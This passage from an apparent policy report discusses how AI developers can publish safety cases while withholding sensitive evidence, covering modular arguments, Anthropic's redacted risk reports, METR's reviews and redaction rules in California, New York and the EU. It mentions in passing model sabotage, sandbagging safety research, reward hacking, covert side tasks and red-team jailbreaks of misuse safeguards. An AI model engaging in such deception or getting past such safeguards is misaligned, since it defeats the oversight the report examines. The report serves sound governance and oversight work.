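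The expert can avoid the assumption by adding up the doubts. In the worst case, the doubt is 0.5 for the restricted module and 0.05 for the public one, and the two never coincide, so the total doubt is 0.55 and the confidence that both modules hold is 0.45. In the best case, each module has a doubt of 0.05 and the two coincide completely, so the confidence is 0.95. In general, for confidences *a* and *b*, the confidence that both hold is at least *a* + *b* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *a* and *b*.

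The developer can narrow the range with a gist, for example by stating that no weakness on the list gets past every layer of safeguards and that it has tested how the most serious ones combine. A cleared reviewer, an outsider who reads the withheld material under a duty of confidentiality, could narrow the range further. The figures for the restricted module are again invented.

| What the expert has to go on | Confidence in the restricted module | Confidence that both hold |
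|---|---|---|
| The interface claim alone | 0.50 to 0.95 | 0.45 to 0.95 |
| The claim and a gist | 0.70 to 0.95 | 0.65 to 0.95 |
| The claim, a gist and a favourable review | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.80 to 0.95 |
| The claim, a gist and an unfavourable review | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.45 to 0.60 |

The unfavourable review narrows the range as much as the favourable one. It is just as informative, though the developer won't enjoy it.

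The developer bears the burden of proof, so a strict reader should use the bottom of the range. If that reader requires 0.90 confidence to accept the case, even the favourable review isn't enough. With 0.95 confidence in the public module, the reader would need at least 0.95 in the restricted one.

Even then, both modules could be correct and the top claim could still be unproven. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) notes that confidence in a conclusion depends on the reasoning as well as the premises. If the expert has another 0.05 of doubt about whether the claims together are enough to prove the top claim, the lower end of the first row's range falls from 0.45 to 0.40.

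A developer can also publish reasons to trust evidence that it withholds. GSN lets an author attach a separate argument about how far to trust a document or test. In the GSN standard's insulin pump example, one such argument is about whether the engineers used the right version of the design document. For a red team, Clymer and colleagues would want to know that the testers were paid large sums for successful attacks and had no shares in the company. The developer could publish both facts without revealing anything the testers found.

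### How the separation can fail

The restricted module may contain the best argument against the public module. Suppose the red team finds a weakness that is relevant only to a type of attacker missing from the threat model. The finding goes on the list in item E, but it also undermines G2, which the public can read and has no reason to doubt. GSN can show this with a dashed arrow from the counter-evidence to the claim it challenges, and it marks a defeated claim with a cross. But the standard's description of an interface doesn't include challenges among the things to publish, and the standard states that it doesn't yet explain clearly how its newer features work together. The developer therefore needs its own rule that if anything in the restricted module counts against a public claim, the developer must weaken the claim or mark it as disputed, even if it can't disclose why.

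A public claim may also be stronger than the secret evidence supports. "The safeguards add at least 90 days to a novice's attempt" can easily become "novices can't get past the safeguards" in a summary or a press release. GSN's requirement to repeat an away goal word for word guards against this within the argument, but a mismatch in context is harder to spot. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the developer patches the safeguards every 24 hours in real use. During the test it also patches them after every three harmful requests that succeed, so the tested safeguards are in one respect stronger than the real ones. The experts accept the difference because they judge that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day. That may be right, but if the test conditions were in a restricted module, an outsider wouldn't know that the claim depended on this judgment.

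Daily patching also means the restricted evidence can go out of date while the public module stays the same. The reverse can happen too, if the developer announces a new use for the model that nobody has tested against the safeguards. The standard suggests a single index that lists which versions belong together. If every document instead cited an exact version of every other, changing one would mean revising them all. If the developer published the index with dates, outsiders could at least see that a public module from September relied on a restricted one from March.

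Finally, the two modules may form a circular argument. R1 assumes G5, the claim that the developer fixes breaches within its published limit. Suppose the evidence for G5 is that staff can respond quickly because breaches are rare, and the evidence that breaches are rare is R1. Each claim then depends on the other, and neither has been proved. GSN allows modules to support each other as long as the separate lines of argument don't form a loop, but a reader who sees only one module can't see all of a loop that runs through both. The interface should therefore list every public claim that the restricted module relies on.

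### Whether anyone has done this

Feakins and colleagues find a split between safety cases and security cases, particularly in defence, but it is by subject rather than by who may read them. The car industry may be moving towards a similar division. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) explains that ISO 21434, a newer standard for road vehicles, requires cybersecurity arguments. There appears to be no published safety case from defence, nuclear power or the railways in which the sensitive evidence is in a restricted module and the public can see which claim the rest of the case relies on. Companies may have written such cases and kept them confidential.

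There doesn't seem to be one for AI either. Feakins and colleagues draw an example for a frontier model in GSN, but as a single open structure. Barrett and colleagues come closer to using modules. They imagine a robotics company that wants an AI coding agent to write software for robots that work alongside people. As a component of the company's safety case, they use Google DeepMind's published argument about scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues aims of its own. The exercise raised problems of timing, such as what happens if the AI becomes more capable while the company's safety case still relies on the component's claim. But the component was already public, so the exercise didn't test how to rely on an argument that nobody outside the developer can read. Barrett and colleagues think customers would benefit from component safety cases for frontier models, and report that developers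 don't currently provide them.

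## Writing and marking the public version

The developer in the invented case has planned a public module and a restricted one, and now has to write the public version, which will have gaps where the developer has summarised or withheld evidence. If the developer marks those gaps well, outsiders can still dispute most of the argument. The best documented examples come from Anthropic, which has published redacted risk reports since October 2025.

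### Five steps for each removal

For each passage that it removes, the developer should:

1. Mark the removal at the place where it occurs. It should delete the words from the file instead of covering them with a black box, because readers can sometimes copy the text underneath.
2. State what kind of information it removed and why. "The red team's method" is a kind of information, and "public safety" is a reason.
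3. Fill the gap with a gist, a short statement of what the passage says that is detailed enough for an outsider to respond to.
4. Say whether any public conclusion depends on the passage, and which one.
5. Ask somebody who didn't make the cuts to compare the public version with the full one.

A general notice on the first page that "some text has been redacted" isn't enough, because readers would have to suspect every paragraph of missing something. The fourth step helps critics most because, like separate modules, it stops the developer from answering every objection in secret.

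A mark beside the name of a safeguard can also help an attacker, because it suggests that something about that safeguard is worth hiding. The developer can put the mark at the end of the chapter instead, but then critics know less about what is missing.

### What Anthropic cut from its pilot report

Anthropic (2025) argued in its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that there was very little risk of its model Claude Opus 4 contributing to a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explain in the accompanying announcement, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, that they avoided the term "safety case" because they weren't arguing that the risk was below a level set in advance.

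Anthropic said it redacted text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read both the redacted and unredacted versions under a confidentiality agreement. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the cuts were relatively small. They covered how Anthropic filters training data, how it trains its models, how the models differ across generations, and the state of its internal research.

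Some marks are much more useful than others. One route to harm in the report is that the model might deliberately do safety research badly. Anthropic lists four reasons to think this risk is low, rating one strong, one moderate and two weak, and notes that it has redacted another weak reason. Since Anthropic itself gives the missing reason little weight, a critic can ignore it and judge the case on the other four.

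In a footnote about the filters on training data, Anthropic says only that it redacted some detail, so readers can't tell whether the detail would make the filters look better or worse. Another passage covers reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing the task properly. There, Anthropic mentions in parentheses that the version it sent for review briefly described its countermeasures. A search for the word "redacted" would miss this note.

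### METR's four tests

Anthropic asked METR to assess the redactions in four ways.

| Test | Question | What METR found |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What kind of material did Anthropic remove, and how much? | Small amounts of technical detail, with every cut marked where it occurs |
| Justification | Does the reviewer agree with the published reasons? | Yes |
| Balance | Are the cuts a reasonable compromise between the company's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency? | Yes, because publishing the material would do little good or some harm |
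| Materiality | Do any cuts bear on the reviewer's disagreements with the report? | Only the compute estimates and some details of how models differ affected METR's assessment |

Outsiders could not have verified for themselves that Anthropic had marked every cut. Because METR confirmed this, readers can read the unmarked parts without wondering whether anything was removed.

The compute estimates were of "effective compute", the amount of computation a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. Anthropic used them to argue that Opus 4 wasn't dramatically more capable than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7, and that experience with Sonnet 3.7 was therefore a useful guide. Anthropic summarised this evidence in the public version after METR recommended doing so.

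Readers of the public version learn that Anthropic gave METR a coarse estimate of the increase and considers the difference between the models small enough, but they don't get a figure or even a range. Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic suggests that a new model with gains equivalent to a fivefold increase in compute could undermine the argument. Anthropic could have told readers whether the step from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 was larger or smaller than that. That would have given critics a claim to dispute while revealing much less to competitors than the estimate itself.

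The materiality test is also worded too narrowly, because it covers only the reviewer's disagreements. A reviewer might accept a weak public argument because the secret evidence is convincing. The reviewer would then have no disagreement to report, but outsiders would still need to know that the agreement rests on evidence they can't see. METR disclosed more than the test required, saying that it relied on redacted information when it agreed that the report's conclusion also applied to a later model, Opus 4.1.

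*Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, praises the redaction scheme as a great way to publish risk reports without leaking sensitive information. That seems fair for the pilot, where the cuts were few and METR justified them mainly by saying that the details would help competitors. In a misuse argument, the developer has to make many of the cuts in the description of the safeguards, which is central to the case. It can use the same marks and four tests, but the gists will be harder to write, because an attacker may be able to use a hint, whereas a competitor usually needs exact figures and methods.

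### Redactions in an argument about misuse

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) is closer to the invented case. In its chapter on known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic argues that classifiers, user vetting, rewards for reporting jailbreaks and other safeguards keep the risk very low, though not negligible.

Anthropic discloses a good deal, including that one life sciences company can have up to 10,000 exemptions from the classifiers and that Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new jailbreak that works across many requests. It also admits that jailbreaks it learned of privately took longer to fix than it had hoped. A company redacting to avoid embarrassment would probably have cut that admission. But Anthropic doesn't say how long the fixes took. Even an upper limit would have let readers compare repair times with the weeks or months of guidance that Anthropic says a non-expert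 would probably need.

The marks in this report range from adequate to almost empty.

| Where the cut is | What Anthropic tells the reader |
|---|---|
| Descriptions of user vetting, jailbreak rewards and threat intelligence | A footnote says that it removed some content for public safety |
| One section in the list of safeguards | It removed the whole section for public safety, and gives no topic |
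| One appendix | It removed the whole appendix for public safety, and gives no topic |
| One entry in the list of recent changes to safeguards | "[Redacted]", with no reason |
| One entry in the list of ways an attacker might succeed | "[redacted]", with no reason |

The last of these is the most troubling. Each of the other entries in that list describes a route an attacker might take and how likely Anthropic thinks it is. For the redacted route, readers have only the sentence introducing the list, which says Anthropic considers all these routes less likely than the main one. They can't tell whether any published safeguard would stop it, or whether the overall risk would still be very low if Anthropic had misjudged the route.

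Hiding the route may be justified, since naming it could give somebody the idea. But a gist doesn't have to name it. Anthropic could have written, if true, that the route requires more skill than a novice has and that two of the published safeguards make it harder. An expert could then ask whether novices might get help from someone more skilled.

The contents page is also slightly misleading. It omits the redacted section between 4.5.2.7 and 4.5.2.9, although the body of the report marks it.

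METR didn't review the chapters on chemical and biological weapons, so its published reviews offer no check on these cuts.

### Whether the stated reason is accurate

A reviewer can also catch reasons that don't quite fit the redactions they are given for. In February 2026 Anthropic published another sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6. It contained five redactions, each with a footnote, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic attributed four to the protection of intellectual property and one to public safety.

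METR disagreed slightly with two of these labels. One of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. The public safety passage also concerned operational security (protecting the company's own operations), and METR wanted the label to mention this. Still, a developer could hide something merely embarrassing by using a loose label such as "commercially sensitive", which would cover almost anything that might put off a customer.

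METR concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic and would not greatly improve public understanding of the risk. It also thought Anthropic could release part of one passage with little downside. A passage may contain only one or two sentences that need protection, so a reviewer should consider a redaction sentence by sentence.

### Anthropic's redaction rules

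Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Section 3.5 of version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, contains its rules for redacting risk reports. Anthropic aims to keep redactions to a minimum and gives four reasons for making them:

- to comply with the law or with contracts
- to protect intellectual property
- to protect public safety
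- to protect personal privacy

The list is open-ended, so Anthropic may redact for other reasons. It promises to disclose the existence of every redaction, but only aims to give a brief justification for each, and warns that many of these justifications will be very general.

The invented developer should go further than Section 3.5, which doesn't require Anthropic to provide a gist or say which conclusions depend on the hidden text.

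Section 3.6 requires outside review only when a report is "significantly redacted" and covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. A report is significantly redacted if someone with only the public version couldn't meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. Any reviewer must apply the same four tests that METR used on the pilot.

The second condition makes little sense for misuse. A model may be able to help with a biological weapon well before it can do the work of Anthropic's researchers, so Anthropic could redact a misuse chapter heavily without having to send it for review. The trust that helps oversee the company can still request a review. Anthropic also promises to give the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, who can object if they think Anthropic redacted too much.

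The definition of "significantly redacted" is still a useful test for any developer. Before publishing, the invented developer could give the public version to a safety researcher who hasn't seen the full one and ask whether they agree with its conclusion. If the researcher can't tell from the public version, the developer needs to write better gists or admit that this version doesn't prove its case.

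### Omissions without a mark

A developer can mark a redaction only where it has removed words from a text, so the marks don't show information that was never in the text. METR noted that Anthropic had told it various things in private correspondence that were missing from the Opus 4.6 report, and that it hadn't reviewed whether each omission was justified.

METR's review gives two examples of facts that no redaction mark would have led an outsider to. Anthropic had scanned the model's training environments for incentives to seek power, but the scan failed to run on 4 per cent of them, though a basic check by humans found that these didn't seem more worrying than the rest. Anthropic also told METR that its tests of whether the model could carry out a harmful side task unnoticed were flawed, and that the model was probably worse at this than the published score suggested. The correction made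 the model look less dangerous, but it left METR slightly more concerned that other experiments had undetected flaws.

An unmarked omission can also distort a summary. One chapter of the February *Risk Report* argues that Claude Opus 4.6 is far from being able to automate research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had no specific redactions there for METR to comment on, although the chapter relied substantially on unpublished evidence. The main evidence was a survey asking 16 staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. According to Anthropic's summary, none of them believed the model met this threshold.

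METR obtained the survey questions and found that the summary was wrong about one of the 16 participants, who had never directly answered. The answer choices were also a problem, because the lowest probability on offer was "<50%". Few readers would guess from the word "none" that Anthropic's summary would hold even if every participant had put the chance at 49 per cent.

METR (2026) classed the miscount as a significant issue in its original review, and prepared a second version expecting Anthropic to correct it. A gist of a survey should therefore include the question, the possible answers and how many people chose each. Anyone checking the gist needs the survey itself, because comparing the public report with the unredacted one wouldn't have revealed either problem.

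Anthropic's next report, the August *Risk Report*, included a much larger disclosure about misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the disclosure that from May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons didn't run on contractors' conversations with the models.

The February report came out while this gap was open, but its visible description of the classifiers doesn't mention contractors. From that document alone, a reader couldn't tell whether Anthropic had described the gap in a redacted passage, left it out without marking the omission, or not yet noticed it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the August disclosures and came away with a moderately better view of the company, assuming it wasn't "silently omitting the worst of it". Readers of any redacted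 report have to make the same assumption unless somebody has checked for such omissions.

The hypothetical developer can reduce the problem by writing the full safety case first, with all the evidence it relied on, and then cutting that version for publication. Most omissions will then be redactions, which it can mark. It can also publish a numbered list of every piece of evidence it used, including unpublished evidence, and show which claim each item supports. Evidence against a claim belongs on the list too. A reviewer could compare the list with the developer's internal records and ask staff whether anything is missing. None of this would uncover a gap that the developer hasn't noticed.

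### One paragraph in three versions

Suppose the full safety case contains this paragraph about item E, the list of residual weaknesses. Parentheses here replace details that would help an attacker.

> The list of 1 March contains nine open weaknesses. None of them alone gets a request past every layer of safeguards. The red team also tried combining them, and its most effective method used two, in (two named layers), by (a description of the method). The safeguards still added 95 days to a novice's attempt using this method. We expect to close both weaknesses by (a date).

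A careless editor might black out everything that looks sensitive:

> The list of 1 March contains nine open weaknesses. Used alone, none of them gets a request past every layer of safeguards. [Redacted] the safeguards still added [redacted] to a novice's attempt. [Redacted]

Every visible word is accurate, but the paragraph is now misleading. A reader would probably conclude that the layers hold, when the red team found a way through them. The reader also cannot tell that the test result was only five days above the 90 days in R1, the claim that the restricted module supports. The editor has not explained the cuts or indicated that R1 depends on the missing text.

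A better version might look like this:

> The list of 1 March contains nine open weaknesses. None of them alone gets a request past every layer of safeguards, but some requests got through when the red team combined them. [Redaction E1: the layers affected, the method and the repair date. Reason: public safety.] Against the most effective method, the safeguards still added at least 90 days to a novice's attempt, with less than ten days to spare. Claim R1 depends on this result. An outside reviewer has compared this paragraph with the full text and the test records, and considers it a fair summary.

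This version does confirm to attackers that combining weaknesses can work, but a capable attacker would probably try that anyway, and the paragraph doesn't reveal which weaknesses to combine. If the developer still thought this revealed too much, it could leave out the sentences about using the weaknesses alone and together, and keep the one about the delay.

An outside expert can do much more with the better version. The expert can object that a margin of less than ten days is too small, because R1 stays in force for up to six months without a new test and attackers' tools may improve in that time. The developer can't reply that the answer is in the redacted text, because the mark shows that it contains only the layers, the method and the repair date. If the weaknesses will stay open for most of the six months, the developer would have to test sooner, lower the figure in R1 or restrict access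 to the model.

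## Meeting the redaction rules in frontier AI laws

In the invented developer's public version, redaction E1 hides how the red team got past the safeguards. Anthropic's redaction rules are voluntary, but a developer that offers its model in California, New York or the European Union also has to consider official rules on what it may redact and who must receive the full text. The two states require a company to explain its redactions to the public, but not to show the redacted text to any official. Under the EU's code of practice, the regulator receives almost everything, and the public gets much less explanation than in the two states.

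### When California allows a redaction

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers developers of models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Most of its duties apply to "large" developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk. When it launches a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. One kind of catastrophic risk is that a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon and so contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The invented developer's misuse argument is about this risk.

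Section 22757.12(f) allows a developer to redact these documents when "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction in the published version, as far as the reasons for redacting allow. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

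SB 53 doesn't define "necessary". In the ordinary sense of the word, a redaction isn't necessary if a shorter one would protect the same secret. It may be necessary to hide a method of attack, for example, but not the fact that the red team found one.

The words "as far as the concerns permit" leave some room for abuse, because a developer could argue that even describing the missing passage would help an attacker. This is sometimes true, but it is hard to see how giving "public safety" as the reason would help one, so a bare "[redacted]" would rarely be enough. However, the developer doesn't have to supply a gist or tell readers which conclusions depend on the passage.

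The transparency report need only summarize the risk assessments, which leaves a larger gap. A developer can omit the list of residual weaknesses from a summary without making a redaction that it must describe or justify.

SB 53 also lets a developer include the required information in a larger document. If the invented developer uses its public safety case for this purpose, the redaction rule arguably applies to every redaction in the safety case. If it publishes a separate two-page report to satisfy the law, the rule may apply only to those two pages. A developer could therefore reduce its legal duties by keeping its most informative document separate from the one the law requires.

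### Misleading statements and confidential filings in California

SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. It doesn't cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

A developer could break this rule even if every word it removed was dangerous. A court might well consider the careless version of the paragraph on item E materially misleading, because it omitted the finding that two weaknesses together let requests through every layer of safeguards. The developer's safest course is to write a gist, even though the redaction clause doesn't require one.

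California's Office of Emergency Services receives some confidential material, but little of it concerns misuse by customers. Large developers must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set. Only staff with a specific need to know may read these summaries. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but a jailbreak that causes no harm wouldn't normally count as one. The office might therefore not learn about item E until somebody had exploited a weakness and caused a disaster.

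SB 53 exempts the internal-use summaries and the incident reports from public-records requests, along with reports that employees make under its whistleblower rules. From January 2027 the office must produce an annual report on incidents, but it may include only anonymised and aggregated information. It must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

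Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation, less than 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue. SB 53 does not entitle the Attorney General to see the unredacted text on request. But the developer must keep that text for five years, so it should still exist if an investigation or lawsuit leads to a demand for it.

An employee may be best placed to start such an investigation, because they may have read both the full and redacted versions of a document, while an outside expert has read only the redacted one. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents if they tell the Attorney General that the developer has broken the law and have reasonable cause to believe it. The transparency report must give the public a way to contact the developer, so an outside expert can send an objection, but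 the developer has no duty to answer it.

### What New York kept and dropped

New York's RAISE Act changed a great deal before it reached its final form. The June 2025 version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), would have given state officials much more information than California's law does. The Attorney General and the state's homeland security division could have requested a developer's safety protocol and received it with only the redactions that federal law required. The developer would also have had to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them.

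Neither provision is in the final text, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which repealed and replaced the earlier version. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York can't enforce its redaction rule until the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The final redaction clause matches California's almost word for word, with the same five grounds and the same duty to describe each redaction. It requires developers to keep the full text for five years, whereas the June version required them to keep an unredacted protocol for as long as the model was in use plus five years. Under the June version, a developer that launched a model in January 2027 and withdrew it in January 2030 would have had to keep the protocol until January 2035. Under the final version, it could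 destroy the redacted passages in January 2032 if the five years run from publication.

The June version banned certain omissions as well as false statements, but only if the developer made them knowingly. The final version drops the knowledge requirement, though it excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith. It doesn't mention omissions, so a prosecutor would presumably have to argue that leaving something out made a published statement misleading.

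A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law. Large developers must send it confidential summaries of risk from internal use every three months, unless the office agrees to another schedule. The office may pass these summaries and incident reports to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General. The summaries and reports are exempt from New York's public-records law.

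From January 2028 the office must also write an annual report. The office can include any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, which gives it more freedom than California's office. But like California's office, it must not reveal anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If the office learned that a published safety argument depended on an unfixed weakness, it could perhaps warn readers in general terms without describing the weakness.

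The office could recover some of what the June version offered. Section 1429 authorises it to consider further reporting rules, including one requiring developers to send it their frameworks. The section doesn't specify whether those copies would be unredacted, so a critic who wants officials to see the full text should ask the office to require unredacted copies. Even then, a framework describes how a company manages risk in general and may not list the weaknesses in a particular model's safeguards.

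New York's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. The June version set these limits at $10 million and $30 million. Private citizens cannot sue under the final law, so an expert who thinks a redaction is unnecessary must persuade the Attorney General to act.

### What the European regulator receives

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security is for providers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as having "systemic risk". A provider that doesn't sign the code can show in other ways that it complies with the Act (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

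A company that signs the code must prepare a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report contains much of what a safety case would:

- a detailed justification for accepting the risks, with the safety margins
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would stop holding
- all results of tests that matter for understanding the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test
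- a description of every safety measure and its limitations

Measure 7.7 requires the developer to give the AI Office access to this report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those a national security law requires. For example, a developer whose red team used classified American information about weapons might have to remove that information, but it couldn't remove a passage merely because it was a trade secret. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim version with the main justification straight away.

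The public gets a summary with high-level descriptions of the risk assessment and the safeguards. Under Measure 10.2, the company may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine the safeguards. It doesn't have to mark what it removed or give a reason.

A company doesn't always have to publish a summary. The duty applies only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and a model is exempt if it meets the code's criteria for being as safe as, or safer than, a suitable existing model. A company could argue that publication would add nothing because the AI Office already has the full report. Critics could reply that outside experts need a summary to help assess the risk, since they sometimes find mistakes that both the company and the regulator have missed. The code gives the public no procedure for settling this disagreement.

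None of these three sets of rules gives outsiders time to comment on a safety argument before launch. Under the American laws, a developer can publish its transparency report on the day it releases the model.

### Confidentiality and enforcement in Europe

The AI Office can't freely publish what it receives, because Article 78 of the AI Act (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*) requires everyone involved in applying the Act to respect confidentiality. The duty protects trade secrets, investigations, and public and national security, among other interests. Authorities may request only data that are "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and using their powers. They must protect the data against cyberattacks and delete them when they are no longer needed.

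The Maltese lawyer Gauci (2025), in *Secrecy Without Oversight*, argued that Article 78 lets companies assert secrecy with little proof and leaves regulators to fight for access. For instance, a developer might resist a request for item F by claiming that it is not "strictly necessary" because the AI Office can judge a classifier without knowing its exact threshold. Gauci wanted companies to have 30 days to substantiate a claim of secrecy. If they failed, regulators would automatically get access in a secure setting.

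Since then, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) has answered part of this criticism. It contains rules for investigating and fining AI providers, and took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Once the Commission has opened a case that could lead to a fine, it can set a deadline for a company to:

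1. justify its claim of secrecy for each document or part of a document
2. supply a version with clear redactions
3. describe each redacted piece of information briefly, without revealing the secret

If the company fails to do this, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. It can also reject a confidentiality claim if the information isn't secret or if there is an overriding interest in disclosing it. The company then has a week to object. If it does, the Commission can issue a reasoned decision, but must wait at least another week before disclosing the information.

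These rules would be a good model for ordinary safety reports because they force a company to defend individual redactions to somebody who can reject them. But they apply only to documents that the Commission obtains for such a case. The accused company has the right to inspect the Commission's file, mostly through its outside lawyers and experts, but the procedure gives the public no access to item E.

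Gauci also points to a February 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice in a dispute over how a company had calculated someone's credit score. On Gauci's reading, a regulator or court, not the company, must decide whether a trade secret outweighs the right to an explanation. An expert reading a safety case would struggle to rely on the ruling, because it concerned people's rights over automated decisions about them. But the same principle would be useful for redactions in California and New York, where the developer makes the first judgment and that judgment might never be checked.

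The Commission gained its main powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, although models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It can demand information, test models and order recalls. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can be fined for breaking the AI Act, but not for breaking the voluntary code itself.

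The power to test models may matter more for a misuse argument than the power to read documents. Under the European Commission's new rules, access can include everything the provider's employees can use, such as source code and the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging of the testers' activity. It could therefore appoint independent experts to check whether the safeguards add 90 days to a novice's attempt, without relying on the developer's red team. The experts would have to keep what they learned confidential.

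Unlike other outsiders, companies that build products on somebody else's model can lodge a complaint with the Commission, which must hear their views before closing any resulting case without a fine.

### The rules side by side

| | California | New York, from January 2027 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What may a developer withhold?** | Whatever it must redact to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey the law | The same | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |
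| **From whom?** | The public, and officials unless they obtain the text by other means | The same | The public. It may withhold text from the AI Office only if national security law requires it |
| **What must it disclose about the cut?** | Its character and justification, as far as the reasons for secrecy permit | The same | Nothing specific |
| **Who sees the full text?** | Nobody outside the company by right | Nobody outside the company by right, unless the new office makes a rule | The AI Office, apart from any national security redactions |
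| **Who can challenge a redaction?** | The Attorney General, in court. Protected employees can report a violation | The Attorney General, in court | The Commission, using its powers under the AI Act. Companies that build on the model can complain to it |

A developer that operates in all three places can publish one document that meets the strictest rule on each point. The developer would mark and explain its redactions as the American laws require, and give the AI Office the full text. American officials still wouldn't see the full text. Article 78 allows the Commission to share confidential information with foreign regulators under a suitable agreement, but it isn't clear that a state office could make one.

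### Applying the rules to the weaknesses and the classifiers

The better version of the paragraph on item E, the list of residual weaknesses, probably satisfies the American clauses. The developer could easily defend hiding the layers affected and the method, because an attacker could use those details immediately. Hiding the repair date is harder to defend. Attackers could use an exact date to work out how long they had, but the developer could instead publish a broad range or confirm that the repair will come before the next full test. If either option would be as safe as saying nothing, the developer doesn't need to withhold all information about the date.

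The number of weaknesses and the narrow margin in the test result should stay in the public version. They might damage the company's reputation, but neither shows an attacker what to do.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't expressly require a developer to restore redacted text in an old report after fixing the weakness it described. But when the developer publishes a report for a new or substantially modified model, it needs a current reason for each redaction. It can't redact a repaired weakness just because it redacted that weakness in an earlier report.

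In Europe, item E belongs in the Model Report because the European Commission's code requires a description of the safeguards' limitations. The conditions under which claim R1 lapses also belong there. If a weakness later proves worse than the developer thought and materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risk, the developer must update the report and give the AI Office access within five business days of confirming the update.

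Item F, the detection thresholds and training data, is less straightforward. Under the American clauses, public safety is the best reason for withholding the thresholds. "Cybersecurity" is a weaker reason because the clauses protect the developer's own cybersecurity, but the classifiers mainly stop customers from getting dangerous answers. If the training data is also a trade secret, the developer should give both reasons, so that readers know the commercial reason might remain after the danger has passed.

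The AI Office may not receive item F at launch. The Model Report must describe all the safeguards, but a company could describe a classifier without giving its exact threshold or the examples it was trained on. Under Measure 10.1, the company must also keep a "detailed description" of its safeguards and provide it when the AI Office asks. An official who suspects that the classifiers miss too much should therefore ask for item F specifically.

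### Proposals that would change the rules

The New York State Assembly's *Assembly Bill 11636* (2026), introduced on 29 July, would require each large developer to hire a third-party verifier every year. The verifier would read the unredacted versions of the published documents and assess whether each redaction complied with the RAISE Act. It would also compare the company's public statements about risk with its own findings, which might reveal a misleading summary even if nothing in it was redacted.

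The verifier would publish a summary of its report within 60 days of completing it, leaving out anything that would endanger public safety or reveal trade secrets. The Attorney General and the new state office could inspect the full report on request. The developer would choose and pay the verifier but couldn't make payment depend on the result, and from 2029 it would have to choose a state-accredited one. The bill wouldn't give outside experts a right to send the verifier their objections. Adding that right would greatly improve contestability, because an expert could then get an answer from somebody who had read the redacted text.

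Federal law could change the rules in both states. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would set uniform national standards for transparency, independent audits and incident reporting to avoid a patchwork of state rules. An earlier discussion draft included a three-year override of state laws on AI model development (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

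An audit requirement would help with redactions only if the auditor could read the hidden passages and report unjustified redactions to someone outside the company. Otherwise, outsiders would still have to rely on the company's account of what was removed.

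## Giving a regulator the confidential annex

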